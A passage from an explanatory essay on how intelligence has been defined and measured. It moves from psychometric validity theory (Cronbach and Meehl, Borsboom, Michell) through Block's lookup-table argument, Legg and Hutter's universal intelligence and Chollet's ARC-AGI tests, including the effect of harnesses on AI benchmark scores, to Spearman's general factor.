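Boring was not a strict operationalist, however. Boring meant the definition to hold only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and began extending it in the same article. Different mental tests seemed to share a "common factor", which Boring compared to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. A special ability was like a machine that uses this power. On this view, the low scores of some competent army surgeons meant only that they had taken longer to acquire their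 skill. Boring treated an ability that correlated 0.6 with intelligence as 60% intelligence, though squaring 0.6 gives a shared variation of 36%. By the end of the article, the comparison with power had made intelligence something that helps to produce the scores, as power drives a machine.

### Summaries of data and claims about what exists

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, named the two ideas that Boring had conflated. An intervening variable only summarises observations, while a hypothetical construct refers to an entity or process that nobody has directly observed. The electrical resistance of a wire is an intervening variable, because saying that it is 5 ohms just means that 10 volts will drive 2 amperes through the wire. The electron is a hypothetical construct, because statements about electrons mean more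 than any list of meter readings.

Their main example was the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of learning in animals. Hull calculated "habit strength" H from four things an experimenter can control:

H = M (1 − e^(−kw)) e^(−jt) e^(−ut′) (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it, t′ the time between the signal and the response, and N the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. The question of whether habit strength really exists is only the question of whether the animals' responses fit the equation. One could group the four brackets differently and rename the groups without changing anything about the animals. But if habit strength also means some state of the nervous system, the claim that it exists has what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called "surplus meaning", and it could be false even if the equation fits every experiment.

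The same asymmetry appears in physics. The hypothesis that a gas consists of small colliding particles implies the law that its pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature. But the law does not imply the hypothesis, so showing that the law holds does not prove that the gas consists of such particles.

Nadia's average of 69 is an intervening variable, which may be more or less useful but can be false only if someone added up the marks wrongly. Her capacity to reason about quantities is a hypothetical construct, so the claim that she has it could be wrong. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted both kinds of concept, but objected when theorists introduced a concept as the first kind and then treated it as the second. They thought psychoanalysts had done this with libido, which began as a name for a set of sexual needs and was later described as a fluid that flowed, got dammed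 up and changed into anxiety, although the nervous system has no pipes to carry such a fluid. Someone makes the same mistake with intelligence by computing an average and then citing it as the reason for the marks.

Even a summary of measurements can contain an empirical discovery. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle, and no definition guarantees that the two measurements will agree. MacCorquodale and Meehl call the agreement a contingent fact. Likewise, different intelligence tests rank people in a similar order as a matter of fact, not convention, and a strict operationalist has no good way to state this finding.

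### A network of laws

Seven years later, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Lee Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to give a construct meaning without equating it with any one test. They argued that one says what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws, which together form a "nomological network", may connect constructs to observations, constructs to one another, or observations to one another. At least some of them must involve observations, so that the network makes predictions that can fail.

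This removes the difficulty about new tests. Nobody can put the same thermometer in a laboratory gas and in the sun, but physicists speak of the temperature of both because the same theory connects the two measurements. A network also explains how a test can become more trusted than the standard first used to judge it. Psychologists at first valued Binet's scale because children's scores agreed with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for another explanation of the teachers' view, such as poor study skills.

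Cronbach and Meehl also describe how the meaning of intelligence might change during research. They imagine a psychologist who builds a test from vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, finding similarities, reaction time, dividing a line in half, and feeling whether one or two points are touching the skin. Scores on the first four parts correlate, while the other three have little in common with those four or with each other. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words, which fits the finding that low scorers misread complex directions and fall for bad arguments. Then a block puzzle with mimed instructions is found to load highly on the same factor as the first four parts. This casts doubt on the verbal theory, and the psychologist has to reconsider what those parts have in common.

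The network can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose a theory treats creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, a tentative estimate is that at least 36% of the variation reflects creativity, so the true share would be between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl expected further studies to narrow this range.

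Cronbach and Meehl admitted that the networks of laws defining psychological concepts were sketchy, and that one could say exactly what anxiety is only after discovering all the laws that involve it. Borsboom thinks this defeats their account. Suppose the whole theory of intelligence is that it rises with general knowledge and falls with criminal behaviour, and an IQ test correlates at 0.5 with a knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison. The results match the theory, but a measure of family wealth might match it too. A sketchy network cannot distinguish intelligence from anything else with the same few relations.

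### Existence and causes

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. If intelligence does not exist, no pattern of correlations can make an IQ test a valid measure of it. On this view, researchers should validate a test by studying how the attribute affects the answers, rather than how the scores relate to other scores.

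Some composite measures would fail the requirement that an attribute cause its indicators. Sociologists compute socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, but an increase in status does not cause the pay rise, so status only summarises its indicators. Dominance seems to cause its indicators, since being dominant makes people more likely to agree that they would make a good military leader. Borsboom notes that the standard statistical models of intelligence have the same form as the model of dominance, in which the latent variable causes the answers. These models are therefore wrong for anyone who considers intelligence only a summary of the answers.

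Choosing the right form of model does not show that the latent variable exists. Borsboom cites Wood's 1978 demonstration that coin tosses, treated as answers to test questions, fit the Rasch model perfectly, even though there is no coin-tossing ability behind the results.

Researchers may also learn little about any one person from a causal claim about a population. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that models of differences between people support causal conclusions only about those differences. Even if 70% of people at John's level of intelligence get a question right, John may not have a 70% chance of doing so, because some people at that level may always succeed and others always fail. To find out how intelligence works within John, researchers would have to model the steps he takes to answer.

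Taken literally, the two conditions count too many tests as valid. Eyesight exists, and poor eyesight lowers exam marks, so Nadia's algebra paper would be a valid test of eyesight. Borsboom separates whether a test measures the right attribute from how well it does so, and leaves the second question to statistical theory. Anyone who uses the marks needs an answer to both. The causal account is still right that a person who explains Nadia's marks by her reasoning is making a claim about a cause and needs evidence that the cause exists, a point the network account leaves open.

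### Whether the attribute is a quantity

An attribute could exist and cause test scores without being a quantity. Michell also raised this possibility about Binet's scale. In 2000, Michell called psychometrics a pathological science, arguing that psychometricians assume psychological attributes are quantities, have never seriously tested this assumption, and disguise their failure to test it.

Michell wanted them to use the theory of additive conjoint measurement, which sets conditions that data must meet if two factors add together to produce a result. One condition, double cancellation, can be tested just by comparing which results are higher. Suppose student group A does at least as well on question 2 as group B does on question 1, and group B does at least as well on question 3 as group C does on question 2. If performance depends on the sum of a group's ability and a question's easiness,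 group A must then do at least as well on question 3 as group C does on question 1. If it does worse, ability and easiness do not simply add.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept Michell's criticism of classical test theory, because a true score exists by definition for any test and so no data could count against it. They reject his criticism of item response models, which researchers routinely test and often discard. Michell's conditions also assume data without error. In the strictest case, anyone who answers a hard question correctly must answer every easier one correctly, and almost no psychological test produces this pattern. The Rasch model allows for slips and lucky guesses by predicting the probability of a correct answer. Because it subtracts difficulty from ability, Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard it as a probabilistic version of the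 theory Michell recommends.

They concede that nobody can test the assumption of quantity in isolation. An analyst who fits a Rasch model also assumes that a single ability explains the answers and that the chance of success follows a particular curve, so if the model fails, any of these assumptions may be at fault. They reply that scientists everywhere test hypotheses in bundles. This is true and answers the charge of pathology, but it does not show that intelligence is a quantity. As Borsboom points out, a model with five continuous factors can predict exactly the same correlations as a model with six distinct types of people, so a good fit to the correlations may not even settle whether people differ by degree. Michell's objection therefore still applies to anyone who treats equal steps in an estimated ability as equal amounts of it, but not to someone who claims only that one person has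 more of the ability than another.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even unlimited, flawless performance could not define intelligence. Alan Turing had proposed the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its typed conversation could pass for a person's. Block criticized a refined version of the test that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

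Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation that would fit into a limited time, such as an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It always has a sensible answer, so its performance equals a person's. Yet it only searches a list, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Defining intelligence as the capacity to perform, instead of as performance, does not avoid this objection, because the machine also has sensible answers stored for every remark the judge could have made but did not.

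Critics reply that nobody could build Block's machine, which stores a reply for every possible conversation. If the judge makes 50 remarks and has only 100 to choose from each time, there are 100^50, or 10^100, possible sequences, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that a definition has to cover possible cases as well as practical ones. This seems right, because if intelligence is defined as sensible conversation, one conceivable exception is enough to refute the definition.

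The size of the lookup table in Block's machine matters much more if performance is only evidence of intelligence. No real machine could hold a complete table for an hour of sensible conversation on any subject, so one that converses this well must produce at least some of its answers by a method that takes less storage. Passing a fixed test doesn't rule out a complete table. The whole answer key to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, would take up about 4 kilobytes, and a version of Block's machine is easy to build for any benchmark whose answers have leaked.

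Another reply is that the conversation does reveal intelligence, but it is the intelligence of the programmers, who had to think about what would be sensible when they made the table. Block agreed, and compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on someone else's intelligence. This reply preserves the link between good performance and intelligence, but it no longer lets testers infer that the system in front of them is intelligent, which is the inference they want to make. An outside source also cannot be enough to disqualify a system, since people learn most of what they know from others. The relevant test seems to be whether the system can work out an answer that nobody prepared for it.

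One can still hold that the table is intelligent because it does everything an intelligent speaker does. Anyone who finds that absurd accepts that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, as the causal account suggests. A network of laws that concern only typed answers cannot exclude the table, because the table would reproduce all of a person's scores and therefore all the correlations among them. The network would also need laws about something else, such as how much the system stores or what steps it takes.

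### What AI benchmarks report

Few builders of AI tests have taken up these standards. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks selected from 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine specialists recorded what each paper set out to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and how it supported its claims. In one of their examples, GSM8K, the stated target is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are school word problems, and the score is based on exact matches.

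| What the paper reports | Share |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of papers |
| A definition that is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of papers |
| A comparison with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% of papers |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of papers |

Only about 41% of the papers gave a widely agreed definition of what they measured. The count of papers with evidence of validity is generous, because it includes some whose authors merely suggested that their design better captured what users want. Coding the papers required judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review covers only what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it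 was. But a reader who wants to know whether a "reasoning" score reflects reasoning will often find no argument to assess.

Some of the problems are specific to the tasks. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, such as a structured data file, so a model might fail because of the format. Others reused human exams such as the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues warn that success on the AIME would not predict success with larger numbers.

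Freiesleben (2026) proposes returning to Cronbach and Meehl in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who look inside models have mostly identified the mechanisms of narrow behaviours, such as addition. Freiesleben also considers the approach of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who judge validity by whether evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of a score. Their approach avoids the question of whether the attribute exists, but offers little help in defining reasoning.

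Freiesleben proposes that researchers write down the network before they build the benchmark. They might borrow from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism, and correlates with working memory. They would then build and check a test for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and see whether its correlations with other scores, or lack of them, match the network. Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's objection that such networks are too loose is weaker here, because a model can take far more tests than a human volunteer.

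More tests would tighten the network, but all of them might still record only answers. Freiesleben accepts that correlations do not establish a cause, but argues that they at least justify using the vocabulary of human psychology to describe what models do. This modest claim is defensible if readers do not take "reasoning" to mean the process a person goes through.

The theory behind the network may also be wrong for machines. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which is unexpected under the human theory. Either a benchmark is faulty or the two abilities are less closely connected in models than in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, which is reasonable while so many benchmarks are poorly validated. But if researchers replaced every benchmark whose results conflicted with the human theory, they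 could never discover that machines' abilities are organised differently.

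## Formal definitions that compute intelligence from performance

Freiesleben's networks draw on a theory of human abilities that may not suit machines. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this problem by defining intelligence with a formula that applies to anything that acts. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) surveys definitions by psychologists and others and condenses them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then gives each part of that sentence a mathematical meaning.

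### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent here is anything that receives signals and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing keys. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't assume that the subject understands instructions, which is also why animal trainers use food. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns a reward, so the task can be anything from a maze to a game of chess.

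Legg and Hutter give an example in which someone tosses two coins and an agent guesses how many heads will come up. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and each correct guess earns 0.1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its expected total is 0.5. An agent that picks 0, 1 or 2 at random has an expected total of about 0.33. Legg and Hutter call this expected total the value of agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ).

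Adding up rewards requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate would make the ranking depend on the rate chosen. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment sets its own balance between early and late success. They also require that a computer could simulate each environment, including any randomness in it. E is the set of all environments that meet both conditions.

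### Weighting by simplicity

E is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight. They measure the complexity of an environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A long random string has a high K because almost no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The universal intelligence of an agent, Υ(π), is then

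Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in E. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 more bits to describe counts about a millionth as much.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent, even when it leads to failure. They imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands each one over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the sensible answer, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to it. A dim player who says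 no survives by luck. The sensible player still scores higher on their measure, because it gives more weight to simpler worlds, in which saying yes keeps earning money.

Legg and Hutter show that Υ puts some simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random scores very low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. A crude learner that only records which actions have brought reward after each observation ranks above Deep Blue. A learner that also remembers its last two turns ranks higher still, since it can discover, for example, that it gets a reward whenever it switches between two buttons.

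### How the weights decide the ranking

An agent's values in all these environments form an infinitely long vector of performance (VP). Υ is essentially a weighted average of that vector, although the weights may add up to less than 1. Because the formula fixes the weights in advance, it produces a single ranking, whatever the purpose of the comparison.

Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of one, two and three bits. Agent A earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while agent B earns nothing in the first and 0.9 in each of the others. On a second reference machine, the same environments might have descriptions of three, two and one bits.

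| Reference machine | Weights | A, earning (1, 0, 0) | B, earning (0, 0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.68 |

A is more intelligent than B on the first machine. On the second, B is more than five times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

Legg and Hutter describe K as "nearly independent" of the reference machine because one machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. This is a small change for a string whose K is a million bits. But K is an exponent in Υ, so a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold, and two bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B.

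One can even design a reference machine to favour a chosen agent. Let the one-digit program 0 describe chess, and let 1 followed by any other program do whatever that program did on the old machine. Chess now has a weight of at least one half, and all other environments together have at most one half. If Deep Blue nearly always wins, it scores about 0.5 from chess alone. A learner that never wins at chess could reach 0.5 only by earning the full reward everywhere else, so the crude learner now ranks below Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter could answer that this machine is contrived, since they claim that the translator will be short only for "reasonable" machines. But someone then has to judge which machines are reasonable, and the formula contains no criterion for doing so.

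*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. A hotel full of guests takes a very long program to describe, so running one well adds almost nothing to Υ, however much it matters to the owner. Occam's razor is good advice for choosing between hypotheses about the hotel, but that doesn't mean success there should count for less than success at a coin game.

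According to Legg and Hutter, the main drawback is that nobody can compute K in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program prints. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Any program that works gives an upper limit on K, but a shorter one may exist.

Legg and Veness therefore developed a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). A tester can avoid calculating K by generating programs at random with one coin flip per bit, because each additional bit then halves the chance of generating a particular program. The agent plays in the resulting environments for a limited number of turns, and the tester averages its rewards. This is in effect a benchmark with an explicit rule for choosing its tasks. Like any benchmark, it has sampling error,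 and its scores still depend on the time limit and the programming language.

Υ includes the rewards an agent would earn in environments that nobody will ever run, so it is not a record of performance. But it depends on nothing else about the agent, so Block's lookup machine, if extended to every environment, would score as high as the agent it copied.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

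In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The definition takes into account the system's priors (what it knew or had built in at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already encountered. Chollet rejects the idea that intelligence is an amount of performance and calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence", because a system with enough training data or built-in knowledge can become highly skilled at a task and still fail at anything new. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies the definition to the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire it.

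Suppose three programs each win 90% of their games at a new card game. The first learned from 100 practice games and the second from 10 million. The third did not practise, because its programmers wrote the winning strategy into it. Their VPs are identical. For Chollet, the first program is much more intelligent than the second if they started with similar knowledge, and the third has shown no intelligence of its own.

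The NIST workshop asked what a difference in the vector of intelligence (VI) means when two systems have the same VP. One answer is that the systems differ in how much each needed to reach the same result. On this view, the first program should recover its skill soonest if someone changes the rules of the card game.

Legg and Hutter also care about learning speed, and write that solving a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. An agent that learns slowly misses rewards, which lowers its value. But Υ is not adjusted for what an agent knew beforehand. If programmers built in the solutions to a thousand simple environments, the agent's score would rise just as if it had worked them out itself. Chollet's definition counts those solutions as priors.

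Measuring prior knowledge and experience exactly requires a common unit for a practice game, a line of a programmer's code and the knowledge a child is born with. Chollet's formal version uses algorithmic information theory and, like Kolmogorov complexity, which comes from the same field, cannot be computed exactly. It also depends on which tasks are chosen. Chollet recommends comparing general AI with people who have similar prior knowledge, over the range of tasks people can learn.

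*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, praises Chollet's definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. That doubt seems justified, because the definition would have difficulty accounting for a mathematician who learns slowly but eventually proves a deep theorem.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to control priors and experience through the choice of tasks instead of measuring them. In the first version, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Because the tasks are new, memorised answers should not help.

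People find the tasks manageable, but scores depend on who takes them. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition built around the tests. But *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a separate study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept a task only if at least two members of the public had solved it, which does not mean that a typical person would score 100%.

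ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) explains that the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal moves, and has to find out what the moves do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of moves a system makes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more moves than this human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 thus comes closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers would, but it counts only moves in the game as experience.

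Scores rose quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task. Larger systems did better but cost more. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported results of 37.6% at $2.20 per task and 54% at $30. The table gives some results ARC Prize listed in the second half of 2026.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
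|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 solved more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap would be surprising if both tests isolated the same general efficiency. Either the tests measure partly different things, or something other than the model's ability lowered one of the scores.

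### Scores with different harnesses

Some of the gap came from the harness, the software that shows a model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. The original low score was therefore partly a failure to draw out what the model could do.

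ARC Prize then tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. More thinking often cost less, because Astra needed fewer moves to solve the games and so fewer calls to the model. At medium effort in the standard harness, it scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,090. R&D World reports that with the adapter, Astra made on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline.

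Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit. Even with the standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 had in July and about twice as high as Claude Opus 5, the best model in July. Similar memory settings only tripled GPT-5.6's score, so the new model must have contributed a good deal.

Still, the choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. On ARC Prize's main list, GPT-6.2 leads Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72%. This reversal resembles the one between agents A and B when the reference machine changed. The adapter scores are more relevant to a buyer who will run the model with its memory intact. Comparing models under identical conditions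 is a reason to prefer the standard harness, though those conditions may suit one model better than another.

A harness can also contain its designers' ideas about how to solve the games. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. It reached about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing the models. Their procedure raised the score a little, because they ran every game with Opus 4.8 first, reran those that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and kept the better result. More importantly, the engineers supplied a good strategy, which is to treat a game as a program to be discovered. By Chollet's definition this strategy is a prior, but the ARC-AGI-3 score is not reduced to account for it. Such methods need not be expensive. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI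 Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which also builds a program of each game's rules and scored 100% on the public games for $2,986.

Engineering also accounts for much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden tasks, compared with 24% for the winner a year earlier. Another entrant reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model running offline on four graphics processors. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes that result to many complementary choices in design and training, not to any single component. Although these entrants had not seen the hidden tasks, they had months to prepare for a known type of puzzle, so the scores partly reflect their own skill.

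### What remains of the claim to isolate intelligence

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that ARC-AGI defines intelligence too narrowly and measures only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. High scores alone cannot settle this, but the leading models also succeed at tasks very different from coloured-grid puzzles. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team pointed to AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and argued that these drew on the same capabilities as ARC-AGI-3, such as planning, memory and exploration. This makes it hard to dismiss the models as mere puzzle solvers, though it doesn't show that an ARC-AGI score would have predicted the proofs.

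Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, was impressed by Astra's ability to build symbolic models of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he denied that the result proved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and said the key question was how robust the ability is. ARC Prize also cautioned that its games are bounded and deterministic, unlike open-ended work.

The high scores don't refute Chollet's definition, because it defines intelligence as a ratio, and the tests measure only part of that ratio. Astra needed fewer moves than most people in unfamiliar games, which is efficient learning by one measure. But the scores don't account for the text it trained on, its developers' work or the computing it used between moves. People also bring years of experience to the games, and no one has measured that experience in the same units. A score of 100% therefore can't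 establish that a system is as intelligent as a person in Chollet's sense.

ARC Prize says it aims to measure the gap between current AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human. A test is useful for this only while systems fail it, and only if the harness doesn't cause the failure. ARC-AGI-3 added exploration and goal-setting to the original demand for abstract reasoning. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas. If each version has to add another ability once systems master the last, the series may end up measuring a profile of abilities instead of providing a single measure of efficiency.

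## What correlations among human test scores show

Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether scores on many different tests reflect one ability or several. They agree on the main finding, which is that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. This pattern is called the positive manifold. For example, people with above-average vocabularies also tend to be above average at rotating shapes in their heads, although neither skill obviously requires the other. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call the positive manifold perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

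### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman compared the exam ranks of boys at an English preparatory school with their ranks in music and with the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. He adjusted the exam ranks for age. For the comparisons with pitch, he used only the 22 boys who took music lessons, so that differences in practice would not distort the results.

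| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

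All fifteen correlations are positive. Each of the other activities correlates most highly with classics and least with either pitch or music. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists now use g for the general factor they extract from a battery of ability tests.

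Measurement error weakens correlations, so Spearman devised a correction that divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. To check it, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The bands they hit correlated at 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. With these as the reliabilities, the corrected correlation is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), which is almost exactly 1, as it should be for two people aiming at the same bands.

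Some of the school data needed far more correction than this. In one group of 36 village children, sharpness of hearing correlated with intelligence at −0.25 before Spearman corrected for error and age, and at +0.41 afterward. That is weak evidence, but hundreds of later studies, many with large samples, have also found the positive manifold.

### The one-factor model

Spearman's model splits each score into a part due to g and a part specific to the test. Suppose scores are standardised, so that every test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. A person's score on test i is then

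x_i = λ_i g + √(1 − λ_i²) s_i

where λ_i is the loading, which measures how strongly the test is tied to g, and s_i is the specific part. The specific parts of different tests are unrelated, so two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

Suppose everyone at Nadia's school takes a number-series test with a loading of 0.8, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.7 and a shape-rotation test with a loading of 0.6. The model implies these correlations:

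- number series and vocabulary: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- number series and rotation: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- vocabulary and rotation: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

In practice, an analyst has the correlations and wants the loadings. For the number-series test,

λ₁² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

so its loading is 0.8. Dividing 0.56 and 0.48 by 0.8 gives the other two loadings, 0.7 and 0.6.

Squaring a test's loading on g gives the share of the test's variation that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about half. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a typical range of 40–60% for real intelligence tests. Gignac and Szodorai similarly describe artificial general intelligence as the variance that AI systems' performances share.

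Recovering the loadings does little to support the model, because it would have worked for almost any three tests. Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so none are left to check the model. Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, points out that any three tests define "a" g, as long as their correlations are positive and none is smaller than the product of the other two.

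A fourth test allows a check. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Multiplying the correlations of opposite pairs should then give the same answer however one pairs the tests:

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168

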